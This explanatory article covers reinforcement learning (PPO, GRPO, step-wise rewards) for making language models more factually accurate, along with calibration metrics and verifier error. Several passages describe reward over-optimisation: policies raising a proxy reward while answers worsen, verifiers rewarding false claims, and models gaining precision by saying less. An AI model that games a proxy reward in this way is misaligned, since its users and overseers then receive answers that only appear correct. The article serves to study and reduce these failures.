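# Training language models for factual accuracy with PPO, and the risk of over-optimising a correctness reward

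## What training a model for accuracy means

Training a language model for factual accuracy means adjusting it so that more of its statements are true and fewer are confidently false. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and it writes an answer by drawing one token after another. Developers train it first on a very large body of text and then, in later stages, on how to respond to people. One of the later stages is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, a scoring procedure gives that answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which the OpenAI researcher John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, became the most common algorithm for this. The reward is only a proxy for truth,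 so training a model hard on it risks over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving or begun to get worse.

### Accuracy, hallucination and calibration

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses the example question "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" The correct answer is "Paris". If a model answers "New York" and presents it as fact, the answer is a hallucination. The model may also abstain by saying "I don't know", or attach a confidence to its answer, as in "Paris, 80% sure". An answer with a confidence attached can still be wrong, but the confidence helps the reader judge how far to rely on it.

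Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the hallucination rate is the share that it answers wrongly. (Dividing the wrong answers by attempted questions only gives a higher figure whenever the model abstains.) If one model attempts all of 100 questions and gets 60 right, its accuracy is 60% and its hallucination rate is 40%. If another gets 55 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 35, it is slightly less accurate but makes a quarter as many errors. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks the first higher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations persist largely because most evaluations work this way, so a model can earn a point by guessing but not by admitting that it doesn't know.

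A long answer, such as a biography, can contain thirty claims, some true and some false. Evaluators therefore split it into single claims and report claim precision, the share of claims that a checking procedure finds supported. FActScore, a measure that recurs throughout this literature, does this for biographies by checking each claim against Wikipedia.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so that about 80% of the answers it labels "80%" are correct. To compute the calibration error, an evaluator groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all answers, where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

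Suppose a model answers ten questions with 80% confidence in each answer. If eight answers are correct, the calibration error is zero. Each correct answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If only six are correct, the calibration error is 0.2 and the Brier score is 0.28. With 60% confidence in each of those same ten answers, the calibration error would be zero again, but the Brier score would be 0.24 because the confidence doesn't distinguish the six correct answers from the four wrong ones. A model with 100% confidence in the six and 0% in the other four would score zero on both measures. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, but that doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust.

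### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of human-written text, and this objective does not measure whether its answers are true. Tian and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with the question of where Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always right, but it incurs a very high loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Paris but also places that make no sense, will probably do better on the training objective.

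Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses, usually from human writers or a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce those responses token by token. This turns a text predictor into something that answers questions, though the model is still learning to imitate.

In reinforcement learning, the model under training, called the policy, writes its own response instead of learning from an example answer, and a reward function scores that response. On factual tasks, a verifier decides whether the response is correct. The verifier may be a person, another model, or a rule that compares the response with a stored answer. Often the score comes from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements, typically about which of two answers people preferred, to predict the score a new answer deserves. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning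 from human feedback and post-training* follows a common sequence of instruction tuning, learning from human preferences, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a check on the answer replaces human preference.

Developers would like to reward truth itself, but having people check every answer is too expensive. Tian and colleagues cite a project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per model-written biography, and checking 505 biographies cost around $2,000. Training uses far more answers than anyone will check at that rate. The policy therefore trains on a proxy reward, a score that is practical to compute for every answer. The developer hopes this score tracks the gold reward, the better measure that careful checking would give.

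PPO repeatedly scores answers that the current policy has just produced and uses those scores to update the policy. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) instead fits the policy to a fixed set of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as better. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO generates no new answers during fine-tuning. This saves a good deal of work, but the fixed pairs are not updated to cover mistakes the policy starts making later.

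### Why imitation may teach guessing

Developers who already have correct answers for a model to imitate need a reason to add reinforcement learning. Schulman, who according to Manke led the OpenAI team that developed ChatGPT, gave one in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to The Decoder, he described the pretrained network as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads facts off the graph and puts them into words.

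Suppose the fine-tuning data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". The network already holds this fact, so the example teaches the model to report what is stored. Now suppose the data also contain a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", and the network does not hold that fact. The answer is correct, but on Schulman's account the example trains the model to produce a plausible title without a stored fact to support it. The people who write demonstrations cannot avoid this, because they do not know which facts the network holds. Training on a stronger model's answers has the same flaw, and Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate more often.

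*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, April 2023) makes the argument at greater length and explains why training with a reward avoids the difficulty. The policy has to produce the answer itself. When it knows the answer, most of its attempts are right and earn reward, but when it does not, it has to guess, and most of its guesses score badly. The trainer needs the correct answer but does not need to know in advance what the policy knows, because the policy's own attempts reveal it. In the long run, the policy does better by relying on what it knows or abstaining than by inventing answers.

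This works only if the network has some internal signal that distinguishes knowledge from guesses. Schulman thought that it does, at least for simple questions. The policy must also sometimes say "I don't know", because a reward cannot strengthen a response that never occurs. Goldberg proposed teaching the phrase by imitation first, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to use it, and Schulman proposed a similar division. Neither claimed that just any reward would work. Reward models at the time predicted which of two answers a person would prefer, but not how much better or more correct it was. Schulman noted that the people comparing answers often lacked the information to check a claim and approved of "what's convincing, what sounds right". His argument supports a reward for correctness, which is narrower than the preference training OpenAI was then using.

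Readers of Goldberg's post pointed out that OpenAI's own results for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT whose paper Schulman co-authored, appeared to show that the supervised models hallucinated less than the versions trained with PPO. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model. The exchange settled little, and InstructGPT is a poor test of a correctness reward because it was trained on human preferences.

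*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured the imitation problem and found a further cause in the reward. The experiments began with biographies written by a small model, Llama-2 7B. The pretrained model got 39.1% of its claims right, and 55.4% when it could draw on retrieved documents. Fine-tuning it on the retrieval-backed biographies gave a precision of 35.7%, slightly below the 37.9% from fine-tuning on biographies it wrote without retrieval. The gap was larger with DPO. Pairs that ranked the retrieval-backed text above the model's own lowered precision to 23.5%, while pairs drawn entirely from the model's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised it to 41.6%. Training on the retrieval-backed text made the model less accurate, probably because the text contained details that the model had no way of recalling.

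The reward made answers longer. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-2 70B, on human-written responses and then applied DPO with preferences for answers that followed instructions well. Biographies grew by about 22%. Correct facts per biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6 and false ones from 26.8 to 35.0, so precision fell from 44.7% to 42.3%. On factual prompts from a general instruction set, precision rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, but the number of false facts still increased. A preference for detail rewards true and false detail alike, and the result looks worse when judged by the number of false facts than by precision alone. The experiment used DPO as a substitute for reinforcement learning, so it is evidence about the preference signal rather than about PPO.

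As a remedy, Lin and colleagues used the model's own answers as training targets on factual prompts and added separate preferences for factuality. This raised biography precision to 47.9%, but *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) found no gain from the supervised half of the method on a newer model.

Both diagnoses are now dated. Schulman was describing the ChatGPT of early 2023, and Llama 2 is from the same year. Newer, better-controlled experiments have tested the claim about imitation and support part of it.

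Becker and colleagues split the training responses for Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, into individual claims. They asked the untuned model several differently worded questions about each claim and called the claim "known" if the model consistently produced it in its answers. Then they built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 302 refusals, and varied only how many of the remaining factual claims were known.

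| Known claims in training | Refusals on 500 biographies | Supported claims | Claim precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Each model had the same number of refusals to imitate, but only the one trained on known claims refused often. Its higher precision is partly due to selection, since declining to describe obscure people left it with easier ones, and it gave far fewer true claims overall. The result still fits Schulman's premise well, but it fits less well with Goldberg's stronger conclusion that truthful answering *requires* reinforcement learning. Imitation can also train a model to stay within the limits of its knowledge, if someone first does the work of measuring them.

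The mechanism is more doubtful. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of known and unknown facts and measured their accuracy on other facts that they had previously recalled reliably. Accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned the unknown facts. It held steady when the training data contained only known facts. If the cause were a general habit of answering without knowledge, any unknown fact should do the same damage. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to countries, giving some city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others random identifiers. With a million new facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on real places by up to 39 points and the identifiers by at most 4. New facts seem to overwrite old ones that the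 network represents in a similar way. This is forgetting, whereas Schulman was concerned with questions the model could never answer. The test set contained only facts that the model had once known, so the experiment cannot show whether fine-tuning also makes a model more likely to invent answers to those questions.

### What the reward measures

Schulman's case for reinforcement learning assumes that the reward reflects the right answer, but in practice it reflects the verifier's judgement. If the stored answer to the Yo-Yo Ma question were "New York", training would push the policy towards New York and penalise Paris. If the verifier checks claims against an encyclopaedia, a false sentence is rewarded when the article contains the same mistake or the checking model misreads the article. Human judges let through errors that sound right. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement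 learning from human feedback*, described the procedure as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. PPO optimises only the reward at the end of this chain, so it makes the answers that the verifier accepts more probable, including the false ones.

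## How PPO updates a model on factual questions

In PPO training, the model being trained (the policy) answers a batch of questions, receives a score for each answer, and is updated using those scores before it answers the next batch. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of it from before reinforcement learning (the reference model), a reward model that scores the answers, and a value network that predicts the score. On factual questions, a matching rule or a fact-checking pipeline can replace the reward model, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

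### Sampling, scoring and the KL penalty

In each step, the policy first answers questions such as "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" Because it draws its tokens at random, it may answer "Paris" on one attempt and "New York" on the next. The training software stores each answer and the probability the policy gave each token, because the update will compare new probabilities with these.

The verifier then gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Before using this reward, the algorithm subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

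R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the question, y is the answer and r(x, y) is the verifier's score. The policy gives the answer a probability of π(y | x), and the reference model gives it π_ref(y | x). The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is positive for an answer that training has made more likely, and its average over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models.

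An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the KL penalty splits into one term per token. Suppose the reference model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.10 and the policy gives it 0.30. With β = 0.05, the setting in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the penalty for that token is 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055. This is small compared with a reward of 1, but a long answer can contain hundreds of such terms. OpenAI included the penalty in InstructGPT to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. The penalty doesn't depend on whether an answer is true, so it is the same for equally large shifts towards true and false answers.

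### From reward to advantage

A reward of 1 is more informative on a question that the policy usually gets wrong than on one it always answers correctly. PPO therefore uses the advantage, which compares the outcome with the value network's prediction. The value network takes the question and the answer so far as input, and predicts the reward that the finished answer will receive. It learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

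To turn these predictions into advantages, PPO usually relies on generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, applied to simulated walking robots. For each token, GAE first computes how far the outcome departed from the prediction over that single step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

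In this formula sₜ is the question plus the answer up to that point, V(sₜ) is the value network's prediction, and rₜ is any reward that lands on the token itself. GAE then adds up these departures from the token onwards, with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Both γ and λ lie between 0 and 1. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ controls how much the estimate depends on the value network rather than on the reward eventually received.

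Suppose the policy's answer consists of three tokens, "In", "Paris" and a full stop, and the verifier's reward of 1 is applied at the full stop. There is no KL penalty, and γ is 1. The value network predicts 0.4 until "Paris" appears and 0.9 afterwards.

| Token | Prediction before the token | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In | 0.4 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
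| Paris | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

With λ = 0, most of the credit goes to "Paris", the token that determined whether the answer was correct. With λ = 1, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the value network's prediction before that token, so "In" gets as much credit as "Paris". The λ = 1 estimate is right on average even if the value network is poor, but it is noisy because it depends on the random sampling of every later token. Lower values of λ reduce the noise but introduce error whenever the value network is wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.95 as a common starting point.

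Low values of λ are risky for factual questions. The value network's prediction jumps at "Paris" only if the network can identify Paris as the correct answer. Otherwise it stays at 0.4 until the verifier's score arrives, and with λ = 0 the full stop receives all the credit. With λ = 1, "Paris" still receives a credit of 0.6.

### The clipped update

Sampling answers from a large model is slow, so trainers usually make several updates on each batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO tracks the difference for each token with a probability ratio:

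ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

Here aₜ is the token and π_old is the policy that wrote the answer. The ratio starts at 1 and rises as the token becomes more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed maximising the average of this quantity over all tokens:

min[ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ]

The clip function does not change a ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and replaces any other ratio with the nearer limit. With ε = 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

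Suppose an answer token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy sampled it and has reached 0.30 after a few updates on the same batch, so the ratio is 1.5. If its advantage is +0.6, as for "Paris" above, the unclipped product is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.90 and the clipped product is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. PPO uses the smaller value, 0.72. Raising the token's probability further wouldn't increase this value, so the token no longer moves the policy in that direction.

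Now suppose the advantage is −0.6, because the value network predicted 0.6 and the verifier rejected the answer. The two products are −0.90 and −0.72, and the smaller is −0.90, so the cap does not apply. This asymmetry is useful because tokens share the network's parameters, so an update that strengthens one answer can also raise the probability of another that the verifier rejected. PPO can then lower that probability without the cap limiting the correction. If the rejected token's probability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.14, PPO stops trying to lower it further.

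| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | PPO takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5 | +0.6 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 (capped) |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | −0.6 | −0.90 | −0.72 | −0.90 |
| 0.14 | 0.7 | +0.6 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| 0.14 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.42 | −0.48 | −0.48 (capped) |

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Training with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, largely because of a very bad result on one task. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. The networks were tiny and had little in common with a language model, but the results show that repeated updates on one batch can badly harm a policy when nothing limits them.

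Clipping limits each step only loosely. In the words of the 2017 paper, it removes the incentive to move a ratio beyond the range, but updates for other tokens can still push the ratio further, as with the ratio of 1.5 above. Clipping also does not limit the total change over training. After each batch, the updated policy becomes the new π_old, so every ratio returns to 1 and the full range is available again. If a verifier wrongly accepts a false answer and each round raises that answer's probability by 20%, the probability grows from 1% to about 6% after ten rounds and 38% after twenty. Only the KL penalty measures distance from a fixed point, and the policy can keep moving away from that point as long as the gain in reward exceeds the added penalty.

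### GRPO and the missing value network

The value network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which does without it. The policy answers the same question several times (64 times in that paper), and the average reward of the group takes the place of the prediction. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation:

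Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in answer i receives this same advantage, and the clipped objective works as before. The KL penalty usually moves from the reward to the training loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that memory then has to hold two copies of the model (the policy and the reference) instead of three. This saving helps explain why GRPO is now more common than PPO in work on verifiable rewards. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) calls GRPO widely adopted in that area.

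Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If the policy answers a question eight times and gets two right, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers have a raw advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Dividing these by the standard deviation, about 0.43, gives 1.73 and −0.58.

| Correct answers | Raw advantage, correct | Raw advantage, wrong | After division, correct | After division, wrong |
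|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | −0.125 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row matters for factual training because, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no gradient apart from the KL term. Many trainers skip such groups to save computation. If a policy generates a different wrong birthplace on each of eight attempts, a right-or-wrong reward gives GRPO no signal to discourage those answers. PPO can still penalise them if the value network predicted some reward, but this penalty disappears as the network learns to predict zero.

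Skipping these groups biases the estimate of how much better a correct answer is than the policy's average. If the policy is right 2% of the time, any group of eight we keep contains at least one correct answer, so the group's average accuracy is at least 12.5% and the correct answer gets too little credit. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers on hard questions and overestimates it on sufficiently easy ones, and that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it.

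*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) pointed out that the division also biases training towards very easy and very hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, in large groups, an improvement on a question the policy gets right with probability p is weighted by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 7 at p = 0.02. On factual questions, a correct answer that the policy gives only one time in fifty may well be a lucky guess, and GRPO gives it extra weight.

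*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also objected to GRPO dividing each answer's contribution by its length. An advantage of −0.58 penalises each token of a 100-token answer four times as heavily as each token of a 400-token answer, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. The paper found the same fault in many open-source PPO implementations. Its corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions, and according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it also removes the KL term.

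Training can also make wrong answers more likely. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with standard GRPO and compared each sampled answer's probability with its probability under the reference model. As training went on, a substantial fraction of the wrong answers became much more likely than they had been at the start. The KL penalty cannot target only these wrong answers, because it also discourages increases in the probability of correct ones.

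### Does the division cause overconfidence?

The standard deviation causes more trouble when the policy has to state a probability. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict yes-or-no outcomes that depend partly on chance. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

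The first experiment used artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes". A minimal model learned to pick one of 99 probabilities for each category. The second experiment trained the language model Qwen3-4B on real gene-editing experiments to predict whether suppressing one gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. The experiments compared PPO with GRPO, with GRPO without its division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and with RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group and also omits that division.

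| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |

All four were about equally accurate, but GRPO's probabilities were too extreme to be useful. On the artificial data, it ended up predicting 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below. Removing the division fixed this. PPO did not have the problem. The clipping that PPO and GRPO share did not cause it, since calibration barely changed between one and ten updates per batch, or with a clip range as narrow as 0.001.

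The cause lies in how the logarithm behaves. Suppose the true chance of "yes" is 70%, and a group of four answers gives probabilities of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the outcome is "yes", the four rewards lie close together, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If it is "no", they are far apart, with a standard deviation of 0.52, because the 90% answer does very badly. GRPO divides by whichever figure applies, so it shrinks the penalty for a confident mistake more than three times as much as it shrinks the bonus for a confident success. Averaging over the two outcomes gives these advantages:

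| Stated probability | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.03 | −0.64 |
| 70% | +0.05 | −0.09 |
| 80% | +0.02 | +0.29 |
| 90% | −0.10 | +0.44 |

The true value of 70% does best without the division, but with it 90% does best and the policy moves upwards. Bereket and Leskovec found that the distortion grows as the policy becomes more confident, which creates a feedback loop. They calculated a similar distortion for rewards based on the Brier score but did not train a model with such a reward.

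All answers in a group share the same outcome in their task, whereas a policy that answers a factual question eight times may be right on some attempts and wrong on others. GRPO then computes a single standard deviation across both outcomes. Because of this difference, the argument should carry over best where the policy gives the same answer every time and can adjust only its confidence. Across many such questions, some groups are all right and others all wrong, much as in the artificial data.

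Later work has mostly accepted the finding. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on forecasting agents, proves that, for a wider family of rewards, the division shifts the target probability of a local update unless rewards vary equally under every outcome. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains confidence with a Brier reward and omits the division for the same reason. In a test closer to factual questions, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing the division from the training of Llama 3.1 8B raised a score for faithful expression of uncertainty by 0.06 on average. However, *Learning to Correct* (2026) found that models given several attempts at a maze task needed fewer samples to learn with the division. A trainer who only wants correct answers may reasonably keep the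 division, but one who also trains stated confidence has good reason to drop it or use PPO.

### Where in the answer the reward lands

In the usual setup, the last token receives the verifier's score, and only the KL penalty applies to every token. This suits a one-word answer but works less well for a biography with 30 claims, 27 of them true. If the biography's reward is 0.9 and its group's average is 0.8, GRPO gives every token the same positive advantage, including the tokens of the three false claims. Over many samples, the false claims should tend to appear in lower-scoring answers, but identifying them this way is slow.

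If the verifier can judge parts of an answer, rewards can be given before the answer ends. *DeepSeekMath* scored each step of a mathematical solution and set a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from that step onwards. A low reward for a wrong step therefore reduces the advantages of tokens in that step and earlier ones, but not later ones. This worked better than scoring only the whole solution.

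Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, applied the idea to factual sentences because they believe a reward for the final answer alone makes models hallucinate more. They compared six pairs of models, each pairing an ordinary model with a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering. The tests were TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions; HaluEval-QA, where the model picks the correct one of two answers; and HalluQA, a Chinese test. The reasoning models did worse. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored below DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests, with 51.8% against 70.6% on HaluEval-QA.

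This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than it looks, because four of the six reasoning models had been fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning and had received no large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. Their poor results fit Schulman's prediction about small models that copy a stronger one at least as well as they fit an effect of reinforcement learning. One of them, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 11.6% on HaluEval-QA, where guessing between the two answers would give about 50%, so it probably failed partly because it didn't answer in the expected form. Li and Ng also report a counterexample outside the six pairs. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, beat GPT-4o on all three tests.

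Li and Ng propose three causes, each with a short mathematical argument about a reward of 1 or 0:

- **Noisy gradients.** If the policy is rarely right, most samples teach it nothing and an occasional one moves it a lot. With a 1% chance of success, the standard deviation of the update is about ten times its average.
- **Forced exploration.** To find rare correct answers, the policy has to keep trying unlikely ones, and many of those are false.
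- **Dead ends.** A policy that always gives the same wrong answer always earns zero, so no gradient moves it away.

The arguments describe real difficulties, but they don't show that training makes a model less truthful. A dead end explains why an old error survives but not how a new one arises. Forced exploration requires the policy to spread its probability across many answers, while a dead end requires it to settle on one, so the two can hardly affect the same question at the same time. The noise calculation also leaves out the baseline that PPO and GRPO subtract to reduce noise. Li and Ng did not test the causes separately, but they inspected 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning.

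Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) uses a separate model to compare each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages. A sentence gets +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer and computes a GRPO advantage from the total. It then flips the sign of the advantage for tokens in any sentence whose score has the opposite sign. For example, tokens in a contradicted sentence get −1.73 if the answer's advantage is +1.73, and tokens in a supported sentence get +0.58 if it is −0.58. Oddly, this means that when an answer is below the group average, its supported sentences get more credit the further below it falls.

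FSPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's TruthfulQA score from 38.2% to 58.4% and its HaluEval-QA score from 48.0% to 83.0%. Mathematics improved as well, since most of the training questions were mathematical. On HaluEval-QA and a mathematics test, FSPO also did better than two reduced versions trained on the same data: GRPO with the answer reward alone, and GRPO with the sentence scores added to the reward but no reversal. The second version had the same verdicts available, so it seems to matter which parts of a response the reward applies to, as well as what it measures.

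*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses PPO to train a model with feedback on individual claims. In its method, Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH), the policy checks its own answers. It splits each answer into sentences and then claims, compares each claim with retrieved Wikipedia text, and labels it on a five-step scale from correct to wrong, with separate labels for hedged claims and for claims that the evidence can't settle. It also rates how informative each claim is, from 1 to 5.

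RLFH turns the labels into rewards by multiplying a truth score, which can be positive or negative, by an informativeness score, so a false central claim is penalised more than a false aside. A text-matching procedure finds each claim in the original answer and places the reward on its last token. Each sentence also receives a bonus that rises with the total informativeness of its claims, steeply at first and then slowly. Without this bonus, the policy could avoid penalties by saying almost nothing. GAE then passes each claim's reward back to the tokens before it, but not forward to later claims.

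Wen and colleagues trained models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, and measured claim precision with FActScore. The models were not trained on the other two tests.

| Model | HotpotQA | SQuADv2 | Biographies | Biography prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 0.652 | 0.777 | 0.487 | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after RLFH | 0.714 | 0.786 | 0.558 | 79% |
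| Qwen 2.5 7B, before | 0.634 | 0.813 | 0.467 | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after RLFH | 0.651 | 0.830 | 0.523 | 59% |

The clearest gain was Llama's on HotpotQA, where correct facts per answer rose from 4.6 to 6.2 and false ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1. On biographies, Qwen became more precise partly by answering fewer prompts and saying less. Its correct facts fell from 20.9 to 17.5 and its false ones from 23.1 to 15.5, which may still be worthwhile. Tian and colleagues' DPO method, applied to the same Llama model, averaged 0.645 over the three tests, compared with 0.686 for RLFH. The two methods differ in algorithm and training data as well as in where they apply the reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward placement.

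Rewarding individual parts of a response also requires the verifier to make dozens of small judgements instead of a single comparison with a stored answer. Each mistaken judgement rewards or penalises a specific group of tokens. In RLFH, the model being trained makes these judgements, so a weakness in how it interprets evidence can affect both the claims it makes and the rewards it receives for them.

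## How an answer is judged correct

A verifier makes a false acceptance when it counts a wrong answer or claim as correct, and a false rejection when it counts a correct one as wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable verifiers, defines the false acceptance rate as the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate as the share of correct answers that it rejects. Both rates depend on what the developer means by "correct". If a correct answer has to rest on sound reasoning, accepting a right answer reached by faulty steps is also a false acceptance.

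### Matching a reference answer

The simplest verifier compares the policy's answer with a stored one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Some versions require identical text, and others measure how many words the two answers have in common. The comparison takes almost no compute, but someone has to supply the reference answers, and the method only suits questions with short answers.

Most of word matching's mistakes are rejections of correct answers. In an example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), "The early Polish state" scores zero against the stored answer "Poland" because the two share no words. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared word matching with human judges on a standard set of factual questions. GPT-4's accuracy was 61.8% under matching and 80.3% under human judgement. GPT-3.5 ranked last of five systems under matching but third under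 human judgement. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) traced most such failures to differences in wording.

Mathematics has better matching programs, with hand-written rules for recognising equivalent expressions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular ones. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers take more complicated forms. On general science questions, the programs recognised fewer than 60% of correct answers.

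These rejections slow learning. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO in two runs. One run used only the rules to judge answers, and the other added a small language model to recheck the answers the rules rejected. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests reached 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the second check, which lengthened training by about a quarter.

### A language model as judge

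A language model used as a judge is given the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and outputs whether the two answers agree. This requires one model call per answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* cites earlier work in which such judgements agreed with people's 98% of the time. The paper's own judge was Qwen3 4B, a small model whose accuracy differed from that of a far larger one by 1.4% on average. The small judge was usually stricter and tended to reject less obvious rewordings. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes the opposite error, over-crediting wrong solutions, as the typical fault of language-model judges.

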